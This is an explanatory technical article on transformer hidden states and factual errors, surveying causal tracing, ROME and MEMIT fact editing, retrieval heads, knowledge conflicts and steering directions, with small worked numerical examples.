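# Can stabilising a transformer's hidden states reduce factual errors?

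## What is a hidden state, and what would stabilising it mean?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token by passing vectors, which are long lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. After every layer there is one vector for each token position in the text so far, called the hidden state. Hidden states interest people who study factual errors because the model computes them before it produces the wrong word. Several research groups suspect that wrong answers come with irregularities in how hidden states change from layer to layer. If they are right, holding the states steadier might make the answers more accurate.

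The idea has no settled name, and work on it appears under contrastive decoding, activation steering, layer disagreement and context anchors. Most of the experiments use open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network), because outsiders can inspect and edit their internal values.

### From prompt to next word

The prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens. The model first looks up a learned vector for each token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out the standard account, in which this starting vector combines a token embedding, which represents the word, with a position embedding, which encodes its place in the sequence. The vectors are long lists of numbers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used hidden states of 2,048 numbers in a 3-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in a 14-billion-parameter one.

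Each layer then adds to the vector at each position. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, transforms each position separately. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) writes the update as a plain sum. With h(l) for the state that enters a layer:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

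A layer usually adds the attention output to the vector first, then applies the MLP to the result. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it without overwriting it, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. This running sum is called the residual stream.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced prompts of exactly this form and found that two steps accounted for most of the behaviour. First, MLPs, mainly in the early layers, built up the vector at the position of "France". Then seven attention heads in later layers, at the position of "is", used information from the "France" position to raise the score of the capital. Four of the seven were also used in the study's other tasks, so they are probably general-purpose heads for moving information.

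The MLPs' direct effect on the output is much less specific. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that MLPs raise the scores of many capital cities, whichever country the prompt names. For a prompt about the capital of England, the MLPs raised the scores of Budapest and Oslo most, and London was not among the top fifty tokens. The right answer seems to need several overlapping contributions, some of which would be wrong on their own.

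After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at "is" and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and decoding turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding, the simplest kind, takes the most probable token, here "Paris", appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The final hidden state is a sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every attention block and MLP. Rescaling aside, the score for "Paris" is therefore also a sum, with one term for each of these, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. A researcher can therefore shrink or enlarge one term without changing the others in that layer's sum.

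### Reading a state, and testing what it does

The logit lens is the simplest way to inspect a hidden state. It applies the final unembedding step to a hidden state from the middle of the stack, skipping the remaining layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if nothing more were added to the residual stream. Applying the lens at every layer to the hidden state for the word "is" shows how the top prediction changes and at which layer it becomes "Paris".

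The logit lens can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens favoured some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network, and that it struggled to extract predictions from several other models. The paper's tuned lens fits a small correction for each layer. A strange word at layer 12 may be an artefact of the reading method, so it doesn't by itself show that an error began there.

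A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from hidden states. Once trained, the probe in *Grounding Probes* computes a single weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden-state vector. It is deliberately simple because a classifier with several layers might compute the answer itself, and then nobody could tell whether the information came from the model or the probe. A linear probe can recover only what the hidden state already encodes along a direction.

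But a successful linear probe shows only that information is present. The later layers may not respond at all to the direction the probe found. Information can also be in the residual stream without appearing in the text. *What do your logits know?* cites work in which lens readings contained facts that the model had been told not to reveal.

To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the output. A common method is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with the corresponding one from another prompt. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used it on two prompts, one asking for a verdict on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the other on the same sentence about Toronto. Three groups of hidden states affected the verdict. One probably represented the city, another directly encoded the output word, and the paper hypothesises that the third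 stored whether the statement was true. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) asks for a further control that makes edits of the same size in random directions. A large enough edit in any direction can disrupt an answer, so a changed answer alone does not prove that the researcher found the right direction.

### Measuring how far a state moves

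*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) defines displacement as the difference between the hidden states of two successive layers at one position, d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). By the update rule above, displacement is everything the layer added.

A second measure, cosine similarity, depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It is the cosine of the angle between them. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) defines the disagreement between two layers as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their hidden states. The disagreement is 0 when the two states point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

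Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and a layer moved it from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The displacement is (0, 1). The angle between the two states is 45 degrees, whose cosine is about 0.71, so the disagreement is 0.29. Other moves pull the two measures apart:

| State before | State after | Displacement | Length of displacement | Cosine disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.29 |
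| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the layer adds the same vector as in the first row, but to a state ten times as long, and the cosine disagreement almost vanishes. This matters in practice because hidden states in most current designs grow longer with depth, so a late layer can make a sizeable addition and still produce little cosine disagreement. The word "displacement" can also mislead, because *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) uses it for half the cosine disagreement, which would be 0.15 in the first row.

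*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains that how far and in what direction a layer moves the hidden state depends on the state that enters it and on the layer's fixed parameters. The same prompt should therefore take the same path on every run. An "unstable" hidden state can only be one that moves further than some reference, or in a different direction. Huang makes the same point about layer differences in general, that they are meaningful only relative to a reference trajectory and an output of interest.

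The hidden state also has to change between layers for the model to use context. The starting vector for "is" encodes only the word and its position, so it is identical in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". If every layer left it unchanged, the model would predict the same next word for both. Deleting a layer with zero displacement would not alter the output, and some layers in real models come close to this. Shibata and colleagues cite earlier work in which layers that barely changed the hidden state's direction could often be removed without loss of performance, and they treat such layers as wasted capacity.

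A steady state is not necessarily a correct one, either. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) builds a reference state from prompts that carry almost no information, such as an empty string or the single word "The", and defines a ball around it. In the paper's model, a hidden state that enters the ball stays there through the later layers, and the output no longer depends on the prompt's content. Such a state would be very stable but useless for answering the question.

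### Four things "stabilise" can mean

The literature describes at least four different operations in terms of stability, consistency or alignment.

The mildest form of stabilising is to prefer outputs whose hidden states agree across layers. Subbalakshmi and colleagues have the model produce several candidate continuations and penalise those with high disagreement in the middle layers. This affects which words are chosen but leaves the hidden states unchanged. If it works, it shows that agreement correlates with accuracy, but not that forcing the layers to agree would make an answer accurate. For the same reason, a probe's success in reading information from a hidden state does not show that the model uses that information.

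A second operation, the closest in sense to the word "anchoring", limits how far a hidden state, or an update to it, departs from a chosen reference. *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the state that enters a layer as a "context anchor" and shrinks the parts of unusual attention-head outputs that lie at right angles to it. In the two-number example, the anchor is (1, 0) and the whole update, (0, 1), is at right angles to it. Halving the update gives a new state of (1, 0.5) and cuts the disagreement from 0.29 to 0.11. Whether that helps depends on what the second number stood for, because halving it would weaken a mistake and the answer "Paris" equally. Huang raises this objection, noting that useful new evidence may lie at right angles to an old belief.

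Steering moves hidden states in a chosen direction during generation, for example one that separates true from false statements in a set of examples. Inference-Time Intervention, which Zhao and colleagues use as a comparison, adds a fixed vector in such a direction. Steering stabilises states only in a loose sense. It aims to keep them in a region associated with true answers, but it does so by displacing them, which may well make their path across layers less smooth.

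The remaining option is to train the model to have steadier states. Shibata and colleagues added a training penalty on large changes in the state's direction between layers, weighted towards the last layers. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model, the jump at the final layer almost disappeared, but most of the earlier layers turned the state slightly more than before, so the method redistributed change at least as much as it suppressed it. The average score on nine general tasks rose only slightly, from 60.2 to 60.8, and those tasks do not directly measure factual errors in generated text. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, train models that describe images for a different kind of stability. Their training objective keeps the internal vectors similar when the input changes slightly without changing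 its meaning. A model could be stable in this way and still change direction sharply from one layer to the next.

### False answers and unfaithful answers

A factual error is a statement that is false about the world. An unfaithful answer contradicts the text supplied in the prompt or is not supported by it. The two are easy to confuse because they usually coincide when the supplied text is right. But if the prompt includes a passage that wrongly says the capital of France is Lyon, and then asks for the capital, the answer "Lyon" is a factual error that is faithful to the passage, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful.

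The word "hallucination" is used for both. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, use it for output that does not match world knowledge, so for them "Lyon" is the hallucination. Zhao and colleagues use it for content inconsistent with contextual facts or logical constraints, so "Paris" is the hallucination because it contradicts the passage. A method that strengthens the passage's influence will do well by the second standard and badly by the first on the same question. Huang gives the example of a passage with a wrong date, where a decoder that amplifies the passage can become more faithful to it but less accurate. The choice of anchor carries the same risk, because holding a hidden state close to a misleading passage stabilises it around the wrong information.

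The benchmarks that recur in this literature test different things. TruthfulQA has 817 questions built around common misconceptions. It scores answers for truth, informativeness, and both jointly, because a model could avoid saying anything false by always replying "I have no comment", which would be useless. TriviaQA uses trivia questions, mostly to test model memory, meaning the facts held in the trained weights. Natural Questions contains real user queries with annotated answers, and researchers run it with or without a supporting passage.

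NQ-Swap alters passages from Natural Questions to contradict what a model has memorised, and counts the altered passage's answer as correct. Memory interferes a good deal with answering from the passage. *CoCoA* (2025), a paper on decoding under conflicting knowledge, reports that greedy decoding scored about 52% on NQ-Swap examples and 88% on a companion set with little conflict. "Lyon" would be marked correct on this benchmark, so a method can raise its NQ-Swap score while producing more false statements about the world.

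## In which layers are learned facts stored and recalled?

In GPT-style models, recall of a learned fact usually begins in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Attention heads in later layers then move the answer to the end of the prompt. Where the model stores the fact is less settled. Facts are stored in the weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, but most experiments observe recall, which happens in the hidden states computed for each prompt. Researchers then infer storage from recall, and that inference now looks weaker than it did in 2022.

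### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object, "Seattle". Each fact takes three runs:

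1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. This destroys much of the information about the subject, so the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they use the noisy subject again but overwrite the hidden state at one position and one layer with the saved clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

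The quantity of interest is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(correct answer, one state restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted)

A large value means this one state carries enough information to undo much of the noise's effect. The researchers averaged this value over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state, the one for the subject's last token at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

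States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes the next word from there. The strong effect at the subject's last token was the new finding. To see which components produced it, the researchers restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately:

| What they restored | Position | Centre of the strongest effect | Probability recovered |
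|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten layers of MLP output | Last token of the subject | Around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten layers of attention output | Last token of the subject | – | 1.6 points |
| Ten layers of attention output | Last token of the prompt | Around layer 32 | About 8 points |

Restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the original experiments restored ten layers at a time. Even these results suggested that the information builds up over several layers.

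To separate the MLPs' contribution from that of the state they receive, the researchers restored a clean state but froze the MLPs at that position at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such gap. A clean early state apparently helps because the MLPs above it can process it, and by the higher layers that processing has already happened.

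GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, gave similar averages, though attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Results for individual facts vary a good deal. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". The method requires heavy noise, three times the normal spread of the embeddings in the main experiment, because weaker noise caused too small a drop for recovery to be measured.

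### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Causal tracing finds hidden states that carry information about a fact, but that information still has to get from the subject to the last position of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-step account of this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention heads at that position then extract the attribute that matches the relation.

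They tested this on about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed correctly with "Apple". The prompts came from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset, which pairs each of 21,919 facts with a false alternative.

The main experiment blocked attention, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The researchers set the last position's attention scores for chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. This made the attention weights zero, so the last position received nothing directly from those tokens. They did this for windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the layers that mattered most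 were earlier. The relation information therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject information does.

To study the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, the layer 40 state for "Iron Man" decoded to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the MLP outputs in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

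That result matters for stabilisation because zeroing a layer's output is the most extreme way to stop that layer from changing the hidden state. At the subject's last token, much of the change that the early layers make to the hidden state is the recall of the fact.

Geva and colleagues counted a layer as extracting the answer when the top word in its addition to the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When an attention layer extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the attention heads were selecting one attribute from many. Giving the attention layers less enriched versions of the subject's state, taken from earlier layers, lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

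The researchers acknowledge that the logit lens only approximates what a state encodes, especially in early layers. They also note that information may already have moved between two positions before the layers where they blocked attention, which is why they blocked several layers at once. The experiments cover only prompts the models answered correctly, so they describe only successful recall. About a third of those prompts showed no extraction by attention.

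### Editing the weights to test the storage claim

Causal tracing changes hidden states, not weights, so it can't show directly which weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change a fact by editing the weights. If the weights of a mid-layer MLP store the Space Needle's location, a small change to them should make the model place it in Paris however the prompt is worded, without changing where it places other landmarks.

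Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The first part of the MLP turns the incoming state into a key vector k, and the second matrix W turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME computes:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the key for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random contexts. An optimisation finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary together. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. If C is the identity matrix, a key at right angles to k\* still gets its old value, but a key of the same length at 60 degrees to k\* receives half the change. Subjects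 with keys similar to k\* are therefore most at risk of an accidental edit.

On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new false answer more probable than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false answers, but the model then preferred the true answer for related subjects in only 40.4% of cases. ROME's edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. The researchers took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

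The next method, MEMIT, edits MLPs in several layers instead of one (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*). In GPT-J, tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8 of 28, so "middle" is a loose description. MEMIT first computes how the hidden state at layer 8 must change to express each new fact, then divides that change about equally among the six layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

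With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of reworded ones. ROME, applied once per fact, succeeded on about 50% of each. Six layers can evidently store a fact between them, but the original fact may have been stored differently. Both methods also edit facts in only one direction, so changing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" doesn't change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which needs a separate edit.

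### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

The match between tracing and editing held on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many whose strongest effects lay in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then edited the facts at nine layers and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

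Tracing results barely predicted how successfully a fact could be edited. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain, so ROME alone may not be a fair test. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 points. It added the most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit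 had to produce the true answer from a noisy subject.

Their own explanation is that tracing finds where hidden states carry a fact, while editing finds where a change can override it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an edit at one layer might outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still find this puzzling, since earlier work had shown that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

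The ROME paper had already conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. Meng and colleagues cited a different study, in which changing the order of layers did little harm. The conjecture is consistent with edits succeeding at many layers. It also weakens the original argument, because if a fact can be stored almost anywhere, a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact was stored where the edit was made.

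The finding about token position is better supported. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, where ROME also works better on average than at other tokens. They tested short English prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch as their reason for studying how models recall facts instead of where they store them.

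The result applies to stabilising methods only by analogy, because weight edits are permanent, while stabilising methods mostly act on hidden states as the model runs. Still, it suggests that a peak in tracing effects is not enough reason to choose a layer to stabilise, and that the choice needs to be tested separately.

### Do newer models recall facts in the same place?

The results above all come from GPT-style models released by 2022. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These included Llama 3 models, Qwen 2.5 models, and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they sampled 100 facts that it completed correctly.

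Restoring states gave the familiar pattern in most GPT and Llama models, with strong effects from early MLPs at the subject's last token. In the Qwen models, early attention layers at that position had strong effects too. Yet when the researchers severed the layers with the most concentrated effects, the MLPs still mattered far more:

| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
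|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues argue that severing attention understates its role, because information can get around a blocked attention layer. They therefore zeroed each component's output across five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words still fitted the subject. Removing early attention this way greatly reduced that count in most Qwen models, but also in Llama 3.2 3B, and one Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The difference between models therefore doesn't fully match the division between model families.

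The conclusion that Qwen models store facts mainly in early attention is stronger than the evidence supports. Removing early attention at "Needle" also stops that position from receiving information from "Space". In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues attribute this gathering of a name's parts to early attention. Without the full name, a model would fail to recall the fact no matter where its weights stored it. Given the severing results, it is safer to conclude that recall in Qwen needs both components and that the storage site is still an open question.

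### Attention weights can hold facts too

More direct evidence that attention can store facts comes from Geva and colleagues, who examined the weights of individual heads in the cases where attention had extracted the answer. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights mapped a token of the subject to the right attribute, ranking it among the top ten words. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, well above the MLPs that ROME targets. The test is approximate because it applies the weights to raw word embeddings rather than to the enriched states that heads receive.

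*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a small transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, using them as an associative memory. An associative memory is a matrix that stores many input-output pairs in the same weights, with none reserved for a single pair. If e is the vector for an input and u the vector for its output, the matrix is the sum of the products u eᵀ over all pairs. Multiplying it by one input vector returns the matching output plus some interference from the other pairs. With random vectors of length d, a d × d matrix can hold on the order of d² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d pairs if every input has its own coordinate.

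The researchers then considered a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and return the answer. It can reach 100% accuracy if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Small trained models behaved similarly. Their accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers replaced MLP parameters with attention parameters, as long as enough attention remained to pick out the relevant tokens.

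In the attention-only version, no single component retrieves the answer. The subject contributes every answer associated with it, the relation contributes every answer of its kind, and the correct one is the only answer that receives both. With a memory of two countries and two relations, and interference left out, the prompt about the capital of France works like this:

| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
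|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Japanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MLPs that *Summing Up the Facts* examined in real models resemble the "capital" column, because they favoured capitals in general. Each partial signal supports wrong answers as strongly as the right one, so weakening one signal can reduce the right answer's lead. If a stabilisation method halved the contribution from "France" because it differed from the rest, Paris would lead Tokyo by 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and removing that contribution would leave a tie. However, Nichani and colleagues worked with one layer and random embeddings, and leave open how far large models use the same construction.

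Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, built MLPs that store a chosen set of facts. In modified one-layer transformers, replacing the whole MLP with one that stored different facts made the model give the new answers. Its prediction loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. When they changed a tenth of the facts, this swap scored about twice as high as editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT. An MLP can therefore be a self-contained store of facts if researchers build the model that way. However, they also found that MLPs that stored more facts were harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

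Under their definition, an MLP stores a fact if its output has a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other answer's vector. This matters for anchoring because moving a state closer to the right answer's vector doesn't guarantee that the model will give that answer. As an extreme example, suppose the right answer has the vector (1, 0) and a wrong one has (2, 0). An output of exactly (1, 0) scores 1 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so the model picks the wrong one. An output of (−1, 0) scores −1 for the right answer and −2 for the wrong one, so the model picks the right one.

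## How does information from the prompt travel through the layers?

A fact in the prompt reaches the answer through attention heads, the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. For example, a passage might contain "The capital of France is Lyon", and the prompt might end with "The capital of France is". "Lyon" has its own hidden state, separate from the one at the final "is". In each layer, every head computes a query vector at the final position and compares it with a key vector at that position and at each earlier one. The softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then combines the value vectors from all these positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the hidden state at "is". If "Lyon" gets most of the weight, most of what the head adds comes from there. In many heads this raises the score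 for "Lyon" as the next word, but some heads lower it.

### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches for the attention heads that copy information from the prompt. It uses needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask a question that only the needle answers. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

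While the model answered, the researchers counted how often each head copied. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model is generating that same token. The score for each head is:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion points.

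In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, only 3% to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head", and 45% to 73% scored zero. Further training for long texts or for chat barely changed which heads did the copying, since scores in a base model and the versions trained from it had a correlation above 0.8. The correlation between models from different families was below 0.1.

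Wu and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these heads by switching them off and running new needle tests. Switching off the top 50, about 5% of all heads, pushed every model's score below 50, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. Without the strongest heads, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With more heads switched off, the model gave a fluent but made-up answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

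In Mistral-7B-Instruct, switching off retrieval heads also reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Switching them off made little difference on standard benchmarks when the model answered directly, presumably because those answers come mostly from what the model learned in training. Performance fell considerably when the model reasoned step by step, because it had to keep retrieving information from the question and its own earlier steps.

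Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is factual. In some of the failures they report, the heads were active but copied from the wrong part of the text. The score also counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that carries a passage's meaning in other words would score zero. And they chose needles that the model could not have known from memory, so the tests don't show what happens when the text conflicts with what the model remembers.

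### When the passage contradicts memory

*Competition of Mechanisms* tested information in the prompt against facts learned in training, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, gave the false word (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. According to the logit lens, the false word was strongest at its own position in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the late ones. At the end of the prompt, it began to score clearly higher than the true word after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

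Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the false word. They also attended mainly to "Google", and favoured "Apple" by lowering the score for "Google" rather than raising the score for "Apple". Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Changing three attention weights in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

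More attention to a false word can make a model less likely to repeat it, so attention weights alone don't show which source the model relies on. Any method that damps the outputs of attention heads therefore risks damping one that opposes the error. When researchers removed two such heads from GPT-2, true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a replication study, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that the result depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Even without the false sentence, GPT-2 correctly completed only 5,179 of the original 10,000 statements. After they filtered the data, the main findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, similar edits raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either larger models spread this work over more heads, or the logit lens misses the heads that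 matter.

In GPT-2, rewording the prompt worked about as well as editing the heads. When the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") instead of the repeated sentence, true answers rose from about 5% to 50%. Much of the original 96% therefore probably came from GPT-2 completing a sentence it had just seen. Dotsinski and colleagues also noticed that over half the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". For these prompts, a strong signal for the true answer at the subject's position may show only that the name contains the answer.

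*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component, such as an attention head, can carry information from both the prompt and the model's memory, and that components behave inconsistently as the degree of conflict between the two changes. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) infers from this work that editing a single head may not reliably make a model favour either source.

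### Where the conflict becomes visible

Researchers have had more success with the residual stream as a whole. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They first asked the model each question without a passage and recorded its answer. They then added a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and recorded the hidden state at the last position of the prompt.

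In the early layers, a probe did no better than chance at distinguishing passages that contradicted the model's memory from those that didn't. Its accuracy began to rise at around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, then fell slightly. A separate probe predicted whether the model would follow a contradicting passage or its own memory, and its accuracy kept rising until layer 16. Zhao, Du and colleagues suggest that the model first detects a conflict, then resolves it in slightly later layers.

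The order is plausible, but probe results alone can't confirm that the model uses either signal. The probe may also have partly detected odd wording in the altered passages of NQ-Swap, the main dataset, rather than a conflict with what the model had memorised.

The researchers also found that from layer 20 to layer 30, the hidden states were more skewed when the model followed the passage, meaning that a few numbers in the vector were much larger than the rest. On NQ-Swap, following the passage produces a false statement, so the skew would look like a sign of factual error. But when the passage is accurate, the same skew might well accompany a correct answer. Anyone looking for signs of error in the shape of hidden states therefore needs to control for whether the model is following the passage.

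### A direction between prompt and memory

If hidden states encode whether a model will follow the prompt or its own knowledge, changing those states might change which one it follows. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single direction in which to shift the states to do this. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own, including in four paraphrases, but answered wrongly after a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, with and without the false sentence, and averaged each set across questions. They then chose the layer where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity, leaving out the final layer if the states there already reflected the chosen answer. This was layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B.

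The direction v at that layer, and the edit to a hidden state h, are:

v = average state without the passage − average state with the passage

h′ = h + αv

Positive values of α move the state towards memory and negative values move it towards the prompt. Suppose the average state is (3, 1) with the passage and (1, 3) without it. Then v is (−2, 2). Setting α to 0.5 moves the first state to (2, 2), halfway between the averages, and setting it to 1 moves it to (1, 3), the average without the passage. Setting it to −0.5 gives (4, 0), which is further from the no-passage average.

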